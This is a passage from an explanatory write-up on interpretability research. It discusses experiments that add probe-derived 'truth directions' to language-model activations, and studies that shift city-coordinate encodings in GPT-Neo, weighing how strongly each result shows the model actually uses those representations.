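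They then added or subtracted truth directions at the end of statements about Spanish words. They scaled each direction so that, according to its probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements, the effect is

(PD after the change − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

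If the averages were −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and adding the direction raised the average for false statements to 0.56, the effect would be (0.56 + 0.8)/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.85. The table gives some results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Direction fitted on | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative city statements | Logistic probe | 0.13 | 0.19 |
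| Affirmative city statements | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Affirmative and negated city statements | Logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Affirmative and negated city statements | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction learned from statements about cities almost completely reversed the model's judgments about Spanish words. This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, or something close to it, when asked to judge a statement.

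The logistic probes had much weaker effects, even though they classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the difference-of-means probes. This may be partly because of how the interventions were scaled. The difference-of-means interventions used the full difference between the means, while the logistic interventions used only the part of it that lay along the logistic direction, so they made smaller changes whenever the two directions differed.

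The last row makes it harder to interpret the directions as truth. The direction found from likely and unlikely texts also changed many judgments, although those texts contained no factual claims. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because true Spanish translations also tend to be more probable. False but familiar statements, such as "A hexagon has six diagonals", would again help to separate truth from probability.

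These interventions covered only the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They also tested how a model judges whether a statement is true, which may work differently from how it recalls a fact. Adding a truth direction after "A triangle has four sides" might make a model label the sentence "TRUE", but the same model could still complete "A triangle has" with "three".

### Moving cities on a map

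*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. The encodings it calls spatial are of the latitude and longitude of cities, so the study provides no direct evidence about shapes.

The researchers fitted probes to predict each city's coordinates, then changed the city's activation in small steps that moved the probe's prediction either towards the true location or away from it. They first checked the result with a separate classifier trained to name the city's country from the model's last layer. Changes towards the true location raised the classifier's accuracy, changes away lowered it, and random changes had no effect. When they moved GPT-Neo's activation for Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for South American countries and fell for Asian ones, though not enough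 to change its final answer.

In the second test, GPT-Neo predicted the next word after a city's name and "is located in the country of". Moving the activation at the last token of the city's name towards the true location raised accuracy by only 0.0018, while moving it away reduced accuracy by 0.496, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest the model was already close to its best performance, so better coordinates could add little.

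The large drop is weak evidence that GPT-Neo uses the coordinates. Changes towards the true location become small once the probe's error is small, but changes away from it can keep growing. After 80 steps, the activation may have been so far outside its normal range that the model would have failed regardless of what the direction meant. The study reports no random changes of the same size for this test, which could have shown how much damage size alone does.

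The small gain was consistent across 100 repetitions, so the coordinates may have some effect on the answer. A more convincing test would move Tokyo's activation to Buenos Aires by a normal distance and check whether GPT-Neo's next word becomes "Argentina".
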